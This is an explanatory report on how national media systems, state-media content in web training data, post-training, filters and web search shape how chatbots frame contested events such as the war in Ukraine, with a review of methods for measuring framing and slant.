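# How national media environments shape the way language models frame contested world events

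## What is framing, and how could a country's media shape a model's answers?

Large language models learn to produce text by processing enormous amounts of it, much of it from the web. People now ask chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, about wars, borders and massacres, much as they once consulted newspapers or encyclopedias. News about such events differs from country to country. For example, a state broadcaster in Moscow and a commercial newspaper in New York pick different facts about the same battle and quote different people. The companies that build the models also work under different national laws. Researchers in political science, communication and computer science have therefore begun to test whether a model's account of a contested event follows a particular country's news.

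One small example is a test that Russia Matters, a website on US–Russian relations, ran for *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026). On 21 July 2026, its staff used new free accounts to ask five chatbots from five countries the same nine questions in English, all within two hours. The chatbots were Claude (United States), Mistral (France), DeepSeek (China), Alice (from the Russian company Yandex) and Lapathoniia, a Ukrainian demonstration service that opened for testing in May 2026.

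All five called the conflict a war and rejected "special military operation", the Kremlin's term. Asked who started it, four named Russia or Vladimir Putin at once, and Alice named Russia after a second prompt. Four dated the war to 2022, while Lapathoniia chose 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea and the date that Ukraine's government uses. On three other questions the answers diverged further:

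| Chatbot | Who is responsible for the war continuing? | Who is winning? | Who benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (US) | Mainly Russia; also reports the view that Ukrainian and Western choices prolong it | Neither side | Arms makers, China, to a lesser extent India; adds that some see no real beneficiary |
| Mistral (France) | Russia "for escalating", Ukraine "for resisting", and Western states through military aid | Neither side | Russia, defence contractors, China |
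| DeepSeek (China) | Russia and Ukraine; foreign arms suppliers indirectly | Neither side | The US; also Turkey and North Korea |
| Alice (Russia) | Declined to answer | Neither side | The US, EU states, China, Ukraine |
| Lapathoniia (Ukraine) | Russia | Russia has the advantage | The US and the EU |

Some of these answers are what one would guess from the chatbots' home countries. DeepSeek left China off its list of beneficiaries, although, as Russia Matters points out, China sells drone components to both armies. Alice left off Russia. But Mistral assigned Ukraine part of the blame for resisting an invasion, which is not the French government's position, and only the Ukrainian chatbot put Russia ahead.

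A test of five chatbots, each asked the questions once and in one language, proves little. The same chatbot can answer the same question differently on another try, and Lapathoniia came close to doing so within a single session when it described the front as a stalemate three questions after saying Russia had the advantage. The test is more useful as a source of examples, and it has one for each of the three things researchers look for: frames, deference to certain sources, and taboo topics.

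### Frames and false statements

The usual definition of framing comes from the communication scholar Entman's *Framing* (1993). To frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", where salient means easier to notice and remember. This selection promotes a particular reading of an event, and it can serve four functions: defining the problem, diagnosing its cause, passing moral judgment and suggesting a remedy. Entman's example is the Cold War frame, in which American news presented certain foreign civil wars as problems, attributed them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and recommended US support for the other side. A frame need not perform all four functions, and many sentences in a text perform none.

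The answers about why the war in Ukraine continues show the causal function of framing. Claude put the main responsibility on Russia because "it could withdraw forces at any time", while DeepSeek answered that "both sides' ongoing military actions sustain the state of war". Neither statement contains a factual error, but the obvious remedy is for Russia to withdraw under the first explanation and for both sides to stop fighting under the second.

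A slanted frame is different from a false statement. In January 2026 the research group Policy Genome published a test of six chatbots on seven questions tied to Russian disinformation. One question, Euronews (2026) reports, was whether the massacre of civilians in Bucha was staged. It was not, so an answer that endorses the claim is wrong. Framing often can't be judged this way, especially in territorial disputes. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) notes that Russian media stress who controls a piece of land, while Ukrainian media stress whose it is under international law. Every sentence in either kind of article can be accurate. To study framing, a researcher has to compare what an answer includes with what it might have included, using the counting methods described in the next section.

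True statements can still move people. Entman retells an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72 percent of subjects took the certain option. When the experimenters described that same option as 400 certain deaths, 22 percent took it. (Entman also warns that a frame in a text does not guarantee an effect on the reader, since readers bring their own ideas to it. Studies that find a frame in a model's answer have not thereby shown that anyone believed it.)

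Framing depends heavily on what is left out, and omissions can be hard to notice in reporting that looks balanced. Entman observes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news carried a real debate over whether to go to war soon or give sanctions more time first, but hardly covered the option of negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Chatbots often answer in a similar style, attributing one position to "some analysts" and another to "others", and a reader cannot tell from the answer alone which positions were left out.

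One content analysis suggests that American chatbots frame Russia's invasion of Ukraine in a recognisable way. *“The architect of the invasion” vs. “a symbol of resilience”* (2026) examined answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude gave in November 2024. The answers generally matched most US and European news organisations in emphasis, tone and moral judgment, presenting Russia as the aggressor and Ukraine as the victim. The models might have learned this frame from Western news, but the correlation doesn't establish that. The UN General Assembly also condemned the invasion, so a model that learned mainly from legal and diplomatic texts could have produced much the same wording.

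### Source deference

An account of a war depends on whom the writer treats as the authority on what happened. In 1990 the political scientist W. Lance Bennett proposed in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* that leading American news organisations "index" their coverage to official debate, meaning that they include roughly the range of views that prominent officials are already voicing. Editors don't need to be ordered to do this, because it gives them a quick, defensible rule for which opinions count as legitimate.

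Bennett tested the idea on *New York Times* coverage of US support for the contra rebels in Nicaragua, from January 1983 to October 1986. News stories carried 889 opinions on the policy, and 604 of them came from officials, offices or committees of the US government. Domestic voices outside government supplied 139. The paper mentioned opinion polls, which showed a solid majority against the policy, 30 times in nearly four years. In mid-1986, opposition in the House of Representatives collapsed under electoral pressure. Opposition from outside government then nearly disappeared from the paper too, although nothing in public opinion explained the change. The study covers only one newspaper and one policy, but Daniel Hallin, a scholar of war reporting, describes a similar order of events in Vietnam in Oxford Research Group's *The Media and War* (2018). He says journalists followed policy-makers,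 more than they led them, towards the view that the war was unwinnable.

This matters for language models in two ways. News text over-represents officials' views even where the press is free, so a model trained on it may well treat officials as the default authority. That inference is plausible, but Bennett's data cannot test it. Chatbots also now cite sources themselves. In the Russia Matters test, Claude cited the UN General Assembly's position to support its answer about who started the war. Lapathoniia took its list of beneficiaries from an article on Quora, a site where anyone can answer questions. Alice, the Russian product, drew its figures on territory from *The Economist* and DeepState, a Ukrainian group that tracks the front. Deferring to a source can be reasonable, since some sources deserve more trust than others, but it becomes a national slant when the trusted source is one's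 own government or press and the answer gives no sign that anyone disputes it.

### Taboo topics

Hallin's 1986 book *The Uncensored War* provides the standard model of what journalists treat as open to discussion. It describes three spheres. In the sphere of consensus, journalists see no need to present an opposing view. The sphere of legitimate controversy includes elections and legislative debates, where the norms of balance and objectivity apply. The sphere of deviance contains views that journalists ignore or mention only to mark them as unacceptable. The boundaries between the spheres shift, usually without announcement. The press critic Rosen (2009) argues that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, much of the American press wrongly treated the case for war as consensus and the war's opponents as deviant.

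Hallin wrote about journalists who enforce these borders by habit, but a chatbot's border can be built deliberately. Alice gave the same reply to three of the nine questions (who started the war, who is responsible for starting it, and who is responsible for continuing it), saying that there are topics on which it could be mistaken and that silence is best. It avoided naming a culprit, but three questions after the last of these refusals, it called the conflict a war and an act of aggression under international law.

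Refusing to answer also differs from repeating the state's line, which blames Ukraine and the West. It looks more like a company's caution than propaganda. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024), Valery Fadeyev, the head of the Russian president's human rights council, complained that Alice and a rival chatbot, Marusia, would not answer questions about Bucha or the legal status of Donetsk and Luhansk.

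### How media systems differ

Who funds and edits a country's news partly determines how much of it follows the government. The database State Media Monitor classifies state and public outlets into seven levels, based on their funding, ownership and governance, and editorial control. Li and colleagues combine these levels into two groups. Controlled state media, such as Russia's RT or China's news agency Xinhua, answer to the government for what they publish. Independent state media, such as the BBC or France Médias Monde, have state funding or ownership but make their own editorial decisions. Outlets can change groups. In 2025, the database moved the US agency that runs Voice of America from independent to controlled. Commercial media rely on advertising and subscriptions, but Bennett's findings show that privately owned newspapers can still follow official debate.

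An outlet's business model also affects how much of its text is available to language models. Many commercial publishers use paywalls or block web crawlers, while state outlets tend to publish large amounts of free text in many languages.

### Four points where a country can act on a model

The first stage of building a chatbot is pretraining. The model repeatedly predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large body of text. After each error, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation a little more probable. This produces a base model, which can continue any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Phrases and associations that recur in the training text become more likely in the model's output, whoever wrote them. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, stress that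 this gives governments influence over models they do not regulate. A ministry that shapes its own country's news also shapes, perhaps unintentionally, part of the text that a company in California collects.

A country's institutions can also help decide which sources are removed from a model's training text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which documents a European model, describes filtering Russian state propaganda out of the pretraining text, partly by web domain, and cites decisions by Latvia's media regulator against sites linked to Russian state media. The developers filtered this material because the model would otherwise absorb systematically one-sided content.

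Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it sample answers, rate its attempts and train it to follow rules, and at this stage a law or a company's politics can directly influence how the model answers. Waight and colleagues give an American example that involved no government. xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind its chatbot Grok had steered answers towards a specific political topic.

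An output filter works outside the model, where it blocks a question or replaces an answer. Alice's stock reply looks like it came from one. Alice gave the reply word for word three times, the first time in Russian to a question in English. When the testers asked for the answer in English, Alice said "Russia" instead of translating the reply. That would make sense if the model had an answer and separate software held it back. But post-training can also teach a model to refuse in fixed words, and three replies aren't enough for anyone outside Yandex to tell which happened.

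Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and the pages they find can matter more than anything in their training text. Claude, an American product, and Alice, a Russian one, both put Russia's gains in the four weeks to mid-July 2026 at about 15 square miles. The figure is so recent that it must have come from a search, and the two products probably agreed because their searches found similar reports. Search can also bring in state media. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, gave four chatbots 300 prompts about the war in five Western European languages, and 18 percent of the responses cited sources with ties to the Russian state, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*.

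### The language effect and the developer effect

A person who asks Alice about an event in Russian and one who asks Claude about it in English may get very different accounts, and the difference could have two separate causes. The language effect is the difference between one model's answers to the same question in two languages. It arises because a model tends to draw more on training text in the language of the question. The developer effect is the difference between the answers that models from different countries give to the same question in the same language.

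Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Russian chatbot blames the West in 80 percent of its answers in Russian and 50 percent of its answers in English, while an American chatbot does so in 40 percent of its answers in English. The gap between the two chatbots in their home languages is 40 points. Thirty of those points are a language effect within the Russian chatbot, and the other ten are a developer effect. A study that tests each chatbot only in its home language would find the 40-point gap but could not separate the two effects.

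The language of a question can have a large effect on a model's answer. In the Policy Genome test, Alice refused 86 percent of the questions in English and endorsed Kremlin claims in 86 percent of its answers in Russian, the study's author reports in The Kyiv Independent. Russia Matters asked only in English, so its test could not have detected this effect. Any national differences it found are at most developer effects.

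"Developer" is also ambiguous when one team adapts another's model. Lapathoniia runs on two Ukrainian-language models, MamayLM and Lapa LLM, both built on Gemma 3, a family of models from Google. The Lapa LLM team trained its version further on Ukrainian text, which it screened for propaganda. Here, the developer's country means the country of the people who adapted the model, although Google selected much of the text used in its earlier training.

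## How is framing measured in news and in model answers?

To find out whether a chatbot frames a war the way a country's newspapers do, a researcher has to quantify the framing in both. The methods for newspapers are decades old and come from content analysis, in which people read texts and sort them into categories under written rules. The methods for chatbots are newer, and most measure something narrower than framing.

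### Coding the news

The written rules form a codebook, which defines each frame and often breaks it into yes-or-no questions. *Clash of the models* (2026) used such a codebook and trained software to detect frames in web pages about two ballot initiatives. For the conflict frame, the coder decides whether a paragraph mentions a disagreement or confrontation between two sides. Another question is whether the paragraph uses emotive language that might provoke outrage or sympathy.

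Conflict is a generic frame, which can appear in coverage of almost anything. An issue-specific frame belongs to one dispute, for example "NATO's expansion provoked the war". Generic frames make it easy to compare countries, but they discard much of what matters here. If one article blames Kyiv for a massacre and another blames Moscow, a coder using a generic "responsibility" frame gives both the same label. Issue-specific frames record who gets the blame, but every dispute needs a new codebook. Even generic frames need some adjusting abroad. *Generalizability of Media Frames* (2025) applied 15 frames from a US codebook to Brazilian news and found that they carried over with local revisions.

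Two people normally code the same sample separately, because a codebook that two careful readers apply differently is too vague to use. Their raw agreement overstates how well they did, since they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage*, Mohanty, Sabadyn and colleagues (2026) had two people label 150 sentences from war reporting as favouring some target, opposing it, or taking no stance. The two coders agreed on 129 sentences, or 86 percent. The reported kappa was 0.77, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 39 percent agreement, since (0.86 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) = 0.77. The coders therefore achieved about three-quarters of the possible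 improvement over chance.

Kappa can be low for rare frames even when coders agree on most articles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two coders look for a morality frame in 100 articles. Both find it in 2, neither finds it in 92, and each finds it alone in 3. They agree on 94 articles, but each coder marks only 5 percent of articles, so chance agreement is already 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905 and kappa is only 0.37. Mohanty and colleagues consider this too pessimistic, and for frames they report a version of kappa that assumes a 50 percent chance of agreement on every yes-or-no label. Here it gives 2 × 0.94 − 1 = 0.88. That seems too generous a measure of what most readers care about, because the coders agreed on only two of the eight articles where either of them saw the frame, so high scores for rare frames deserve some suspicion.

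### How the war looks from five countries

Mohanty and colleagues built a corpus of 246,229 articles about the war in Ukraine, published between February 2022 and August 2024 by eleven outlets in Russia, Ukraine, China, the United States and the United Kingdom. Software translated the Russian and Chinese articles into English. Microsoft's language model Phi-4 then marked which frames each article used from a set of nine generic ones, including security, economy, law, politics and morality.

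The frames differ less between countries than one might expect. Security is the most common frame at every outlet, and its share is highest in Ukrainian media. Politics comes second and is more prominent in Russian and Chinese coverage. Chinese outlets and the *Financial Times* write most about the economy, and Russian outlets write more than others about legal topics. Explicit moral argument is extremely rare everywhere, which is surprising for coverage of a war.

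The countries differ much more clearly in their stance towards Ukraine. Between the first 15 days of the war and the last 15 days of the collection, Russian coverage went from mildly negative to overwhelmingly hostile, and Chinese coverage from mildly favourable to mildly opposed. American coverage became more supportive, while British coverage became more variable. The outlets seldom rebut each other directly. On Bucha, the Russian agency TASS cited residents who accused Ukrainian nationalists of torture, while Ukraine's Censor.net cited eyewitnesses to systematic killings by the Russian army. Recording only generic frames could have made these two reports look nearly identical.

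Some of these groups are too narrow to represent a country's media. CNN is the only American outlet in the corpus and the *Financial Times* the only British one, so the British interest in economics probably reflects the newspaper's focus on business. The selection rules also varied. The Russian articles came from sections devoted to the "special operation", whereas the search terms for Xinhua included the bare word "Russia", which could have matched ordinary trade stories.

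### Asking a model to agree or to choose

Researchers could code a chatbot's answers as they code newspapers, but few do. Asking the model for a number is quicker. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, wrote ten pairs of opposing statements about the war in Ukraine and had three American models score their agreement with each statement. In one pair, the first statement assigns substantial responsibility for the war to NATO's expansion and the second assigns it to Russia's expansionist foreign policy. The balance is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. Chupilkin found that the models leaned towards Ukraine in all 112 languages tested, but by varying amounts.

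Pairing is a sensible precaution because some models agree with almost anything, and subtracting one score from the other cancels that tendency. But the subtraction also loses information. A model that scores 20 on the pro-Russian side and 70 on the other has a balance of −50, and so does one that scores 45 and 95, although the second agrees much more with the pro-Russian side. More importantly for framing, a model may endorse a statement about NATO when shown one but never mention NATO when a user asks why the war began.

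Forced choice prevents a model from agreeing with both sides. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) gave models paired scenarios covering 28 pairs of countries and made them choose. They measure preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of one choice over the other. Zero is an even split, 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and 3 means about 20 to 1. Base models often ramble when asked an open question, but with forced choice a researcher can read off the probability that the model gives to each option. This allowed Bladon and Bent to compare models before and after post-training. But a model has to pick a side even where it would normally describe both, so a strong preference under forced choice may not be visible to ordinary users.

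### Comparing and rating whole answers

In pairwise comparison, a person or a model judge reads two full answers to the same question and picks the one more favourable to, say, the Chinese government. Waight and colleagues used this kind of measure to compare a model with versions of it given extra training on Chinese news. If two versions are equally favourable, the judge should pick each about half the time.

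People find it easier to say which of two answers is warmer than to rate one on a scale, so the method is fairly reliable. It measures how often one answer is warmer, but not by how much. A model that is very slightly warmer in every answer wins 100 percent of comparisons, while one that is much warmer in half its answers and identical in the rest wins 75 percent, if the judge splits the ties evenly. The comparison is also relative, so it can't show whether both answers are propaganda.

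Absolute ratings avoid that problem. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used GPT-4o to grade each answer for Chinese state propaganda and anti-American sentiment under written criteria, and a human annotator checked some of the grades. But the criteria are hard to set, because someone has to decide when a claim that a government likes counts as propaganda.

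### Counting what is missing

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from the United States, Israel, France, China and Russia to describe 2,371 political figures, and sorted refusals into three types. An error refusal is a moderation error instead of an answer. A canned refusal repeats word for word across different questions, like Alice's stock reply about the war, which suggests separate filtering software. They called every other refusal a generated refusal and attributed it to the model's own tuning.

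Generated refusals vary in wording, so a second language model identified them by comparing each reply with the person's Wikipedia summary. Some of its labels were questionable. For example, it marked as a refusal a reply in which Gemini noted that there are two famous people named Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut. A model may also decline because it lacks information about the person. Gemini refused more often with its default safety filters on than with most of them off, so a test through a developer interface may understate how often ordinary users encounter refusals.

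Omissions are harder to measure, because any answer about a politician leaves out most of what could be said. Noels and colleagues compare each model's answer with those of the other models. An evaluator model labels whether each answer praises or accuses the person in relation to a list of human rights, international crimes and UN development goals. If at least 80 percent of the models that gave a valid description include a particular accusation or point of praise, the researchers count leaving it out as soft censorship.

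With 14 valid answers, at least 12 models must mention a point to meet the 80 percent threshold. If 12 mention that a general was accused of war crimes and two do not, those two are counted as omitting it. If only 11 mention it, there is no consensus under the rule, so no omissions are counted. The panel contained three Chinese models. An accusation that all three left out and the other eleven included would therefore reach only 78.6 percent and go undetected, although this is the case a researcher looking for national taboos would most want to catch. Noels and colleagues warn of the opposite error, that a mostly Western panel may exaggerate omissions by non-Western models. Both errors can occur in the same dataset.

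They also did not adjust for answer length. The models with high omission rates tended to write shorter answers, which leave out more of everything. Comparing answers of similar length, or asking a follow-up question about the missing point, would help separate brevity from avoidance.

### Wording and syntax

Grammar can also frame an event. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026) studied how four models reasoned about 111 questions on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Most questions concerned territory, such as whether one side would control a given city by a given date. The team collected 444 reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards its answer) and searched about 159,000 words for patterns.

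Sentences built like "Despite Ukrainian resistance, Russia continues to advance" appeared 30 times. The reverse construction, in which Ukraine holds despite Russian challenges, appeared 6 times. Both sides act in each sentence, but the "despite" clause presents one side's action as an obstacle that the other overcame. Other counts were at least as lopsided:

| Pattern in the traces | Russia | Ukraine |
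|---|---|---|
| "capture" | 143 | 16 |
| "advance into" | 77 | 0 |
| "if [this side] succeeds" | 60 | 0 |
| "if [this side] fails" | 2 | 5 |

Some of this imbalance comes from the events and the questions, not from slant. Russia was attacking in many of these places, and a model asked whether Russia will capture a town is bound to use "capture" near "Russia". The counts can't show how much of the imbalance this explains, because they have no comparison group, such as traces written after reading another country's press. A model's wording can also differ from its conclusion. The model with the most "if Russia succeeds" phrases had training data that extended past the outcomes, and its forecasts seem to reflect the fact that most of the captures never happened.

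The forecasting experiment in the same study is stronger evidence, because it changes the text while holding the model and the question fixed. With only basic market information, three models overestimated the chance of Russian capture by an average of 2.0 percentage points, relative to the market price a week later. After the researchers added a price chart, English-language news, a war map and traders' comments, the overestimate rose to 3.4 points. The increase was statistically significant for two of the three models. When this material raised a forecast of capture, the increase was wrong 64 to 72 percent of the time. Adding Ukrainian military sources lowered the average overestimate slightly, to 3.2 points.

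So documents supplied with a question, as in retrieval, can shift a model's answers about a war in a consistent direction. The experiment can't isolate framing as the cause, because the documents also contained facts and opinions that could have shifted the answers. It also didn't test the effect of text learned in training.

### Separating the language from the developer

Whatever the measure, a study of national slant needs at least two models and two languages. Suppose a home model and a foreign model answer questions about a dispute involving the home government, and coders count how often the answers favour that government. All numbers here are invented:

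| | Home language | English | Language effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home model | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Foreign model | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Developer effect | 40 points | 30 points | |

The home model is 40 points more favourable than the foreign one in the home language and 30 points more favourable in English, so the average developer effect is 35 points. Switching from English to the home language adds 20 points for the home model and 10 for the foreign one, so the average language effect is 15 points.

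The interaction measures how much one effect depends on the other. Here it is 20 − 10 = 10 points, and subtracting the developer effects (40 − 30) gives the same result. It could arise if the home developer tuned its home-language answers more heavily or trained on more home-language news.

Interactions are harder to estimate precisely than average effects. With 100 independent answers in each of the four cells, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 9 points for each average effect and about 18 for the interaction. The 35-point developer effect would be far larger than its margin of error, but the 10-point interaction would fall within its own, so the true interaction could easily be zero.

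*Friend or Foe* (2026) compared Lapa, the Ukrainian adaptation of Google's Gemma, with Saiga, a model tuned for Russian. Over ten expert-style prompts, the average gap between them was 15 points in English, 19 in Ukrainian and 27.5 in Russian. Unexpectedly, Saiga gave more support to the Ukrainian position. Ten prompts and one model per side can't establish a rule about Russian and Ukrainian developers. The same caution applies to any study with a single model from each country, because an apparent developer effect may be a difference between two products that has little to do with where they were made.

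### What a direct test would need

None of the measures so far compares a model's frames with those of a country's press. In a direct test, researchers would collect news about a set of events, ask models about the same events, and have coders apply one codebook to both. They would then calculate how much each model's mix of frames differs from that of the home press and that of a foreign press.

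Take two countries that claim the same islands, and suppose coders record the main frame of each article and each answer (these numbers are also invented):

| Main frame | Home press | Foreign press | Home model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical right | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| International law | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Military threat | 35% | 25% | 30% |
| Fishing and trade | 15% | 25% | 20% |

A simple measure of distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in frame shares. The differences between the model and the home press are 10, 10, 5 and 5, which add up to 30 and give a distance of 15 points. This means 15 percent of the model's answers would have to switch frames to match the home press. The distance to the foreign press is (20 + 20 + 5 + 5) / 2 = 25 points, so the model is closer to the home press. The two presses are 40 points apart.

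That result would still need to be compared with the usual variation among the home country's newspapers. If two of them typically differ by 15 points, the 10-point difference between the model's two distances isn't impressive. Researchers should also test a foreign model in the same language, because if it is just as close to the home press, the closeness isn't due to the home developer. Closeness alone would not prove that the model learned its frames from the press, which would require changing the training text and measuring again.

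Shabat, Guy and Radinsky (2026), in *Propaganda Signals in LLMs*, come closest to this design. They wrote neutral English statements about events in the war and paired each one with Russian-oriented and Ukrainian-oriented texts from news outlets and Telegram channels. They then measured which side's text was nearer in meaning to each model's output, and analysed the outputs for five groups of techniques, including narrative framing, source credibility and the choice of place names. The models had leanings that persisted when the prompts changed, and standard tests of factual accuracy did not detect them. This is good evidence that a model can be accurate and still lean. However, nearness in meaning depends on topic and vocabulary as well as framing. The reference texts also represent only the two sides of the war, so the comparison can't show how close a Chinese or American model is to the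 Chinese or American press.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has a design that would suit a study of framing, but it measures values and compares models with survey respondents rather than newspapers. It gave two values questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared their answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people. All twenty models were closer to the Americans, and prompting in Chinese reduced the difference only slightly. Without the American respondents, the study could have measured how far each Chinese model was from Chinese respondents, but there would have been nothing to judge that distance by.

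Most audits instead measure favourability, or how positively an answer treats a government, leader or side. Favourability overlaps with framing, but one can change without the other. For example, an answer can adopt the home press's account of the islands as a question of historical right, then criticise the government for defending that right clumsily. The answer would score as unfavourable even though its framing is entirely domestic.

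### What can distort the results

Translation can distort any comparison across languages. If the word chosen for "justified" is stronger in Swahili than in English, agreement will be lower in Swahili for reasons unrelated to politics. Chupilkin generated and checked the translations automatically, so this problem could affect at least some of the 112 languages. Software that codes frames can also be less accurate in some languages than in others. The classifier in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) was right 67 percent of the time on the kind of American news it was trained on and 53 percent on Portuguese-language articles, with particular trouble on abstract frames such as morality and fairness. Errors of this size could make two countries' news coverage look different even if the framing were identical.

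The choice of prompts can determine whether a study finds a problem. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, sampled questions systematically and found much lower rates of Kremlin-aligned answers than earlier small studies had suggested, especially for questions that resemble ordinary searches. Loaded questions are still worth testing because some users ask them, but their results should be reported separately. An Estonian benchmark takes a similar approach, with neutral, biased and manipulative versions of its questions, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models*.

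Random variation is the easiest problem to fix, and repeating each question helps. Chupilkin asked each one ten times. But asking one question about Crimea ten times doesn't show how results vary across topics, so the uncertainty calculation also has to account for the choice of topics. Chupilkin did this by recalculating the results 10,000 times with random draws from the ten topic pairs.

The choice of a neutral baseline has no such remedy. In *What does AI think about Ukraine*, the Ukrainian data-journalism site Texty offered models four statements about Ukrainian national identity. It labelled the first, that this identity is strong and clearly distinct from Russia's, as the Ukrainian perspective. Its label for the statement that internal divisions and outside pressure call the identity's integrity into question was "Western neutrality". Many Western historians would choose the first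 statement, and the test would record them as pro-Ukrainian. Numerical baselines can also be wrong. The Polymarket prices that Khandoga and colleagues used overestimated Russian captures by 3.5 points. It is safer to report distances from several named reference points and call none of them neutral.

Judges can have a national slant of their own. Yavuz, Kabir and Özkan (2025), in *Geopolitical Parallax*, tested this with embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They trained simple classifiers on 658 news articles that people had rated for qualities such as subjectivity, using 12 embedding models they class as Chinese in origin and 10 they class as Western. All the classifiers then scored the same texts about Palestine. On average, classifiers built on Western models gave the texts a probability of being subjective about 0.11 higher than those built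 on Chinese models did.

The texts were synthetic and nobody had rated them by hand, so it is unclear which group was closer to human judgment. All the Western models came from two companies, so the gap may reflect their engineering more than their country. Another comparison in the study is weaker, because it sets Chinese models' scores for texts about the United States against Western models' scores for texts about China. It leaves out each group's scores for texts about its own country, so the subject and the judge change together. Still, the Palestine result is a warning for any study that measures similarity in meaning, since such measures usually rely on embeddings.

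Judges that grade answers raise the same worry. The Estonian benchmark used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade 60 models, and Claude models ranked highest. Disinformation experts had validated the judge, and the Claude models may have been the best, but a judge that shares its training with some of the models it grades can't establish that alone. Phrasing can also mislead judges. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reframing a Chinese news headline changed how misleading and how serious four model families judged it to be. Using judges from several countries and having native speakers check a sample in every language would at least show how much a result depends on the grader.

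## How much state media is in the text that models learn from?

A country's press can shape a model's answers through pretraining only if its articles, or copies of them, are in the training text. Companies rarely disclose what they train on, but many start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and several cleaned versions of it are open to anyone. Two research teams have searched such versions for state media, one by looking for the web addresses of state outlets and the other by looking for their wording.

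### Counting pages by web address

Li and colleagues built WorldStateMedia, a dataset released in 2026, by searching web-crawl data for pages from state media outlets' websites. They started from State Media Monitor's list of outlets and its 2025 labels. The list includes each outlet's channels, stations and newspapers but often omits their websites, so the team had GPT-3.5 Turbo suggest the addresses and then checked them by hand. This gave them 1,183 addresses for 640 outlets. They extracted every page at those addresses from FineWeb, a cleaned set of English pages crawled between mid-2013 and mid-2025, and from FineWeb-2, its counterpart for other languages, which ends in mid-2024. After dropping countries and languages with very few pages, they had 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

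About 79 million of these are in English, of which only 21 million are distinct. Common Crawl collects the same pages repeatedly. FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because its developers found that models trained on fully deduplicated text performed worse. A state agency's article that stays online for years can therefore appear in the training text many times, which makes a model more likely to memorise it.

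The United States has the most English pages (15.7 million), followed by Russia (8.3 million), Australia, the United Kingdom and Canada. China has 2.4 million, fewer than Singapore, South Africa or Qatar. All the pages from those three countries count as controlled, including those of Qatar's Al Jazeera. Controlled state media in English therefore includes much more than Russian and Chinese propaganda.

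### From 39 to 93 percent

Among state media pages in English, controlled outlets supplied 39 percent in the first crawl of 2013 and 93 percent in the last crawl of 2025. It would be easy to misread this as a flood of propaganda. The denominator is state media pages only, and these never reached 1 percent of all pages. Multiplying the two shares shows what happened to the training text as a whole:

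| Share of English pages | First crawl, 2013 | Early 2017 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State media, of all pages | 0.36% | 0.6% | 0.19% |
| Controlled, of state media pages | 39% | 64% | 93% |
| Controlled, of all pages | 0.14% | 0.39% | 0.18% |
| Independent, of all pages | 0.22% | 0.20% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share of the English text was only slightly larger in 2025 than in 2013, and less than half what it had been in 2017. Independent outlets nearly disappeared from it.

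The controlled share shifted abruptly twice. One shift came in the autumn of 2016, when the share jumped from 36 to 60 percent between two crawls about a month apart. The number of controlled pages more than doubled, while the number of independent pages held steady. State outlets probably didn't double their output in a month, so a change in which sites Common Crawl visited seems a better explanation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such changes may affect their trends.

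The second shift, unlike the first, happened because independent pages fell several-fold while controlled pages changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to publishers blocking web crawlers. They date the shift to late 2024, but in their own figures for each crawl, the controlled share had already risen from about 70 percent in late 2023 to above 80 percent in early 2024.

Publishers block crawlers mainly through a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of a site that crawlers may collect. Crawlers can ignore the file, but the major AI crawlers generally respect it. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined these files on about 3,200 reputable news sites and 500 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Sixty percent of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9 percent of the misinformation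 sites. In archived copies, the figure for reputable sites rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to nearly 60 percent in May 2025. Between 40 and 50 percent of the reputable sites barred CCBot, the crawler that collects pages for Common Crawl. Only 9.5 percent of websites in general do so, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025).

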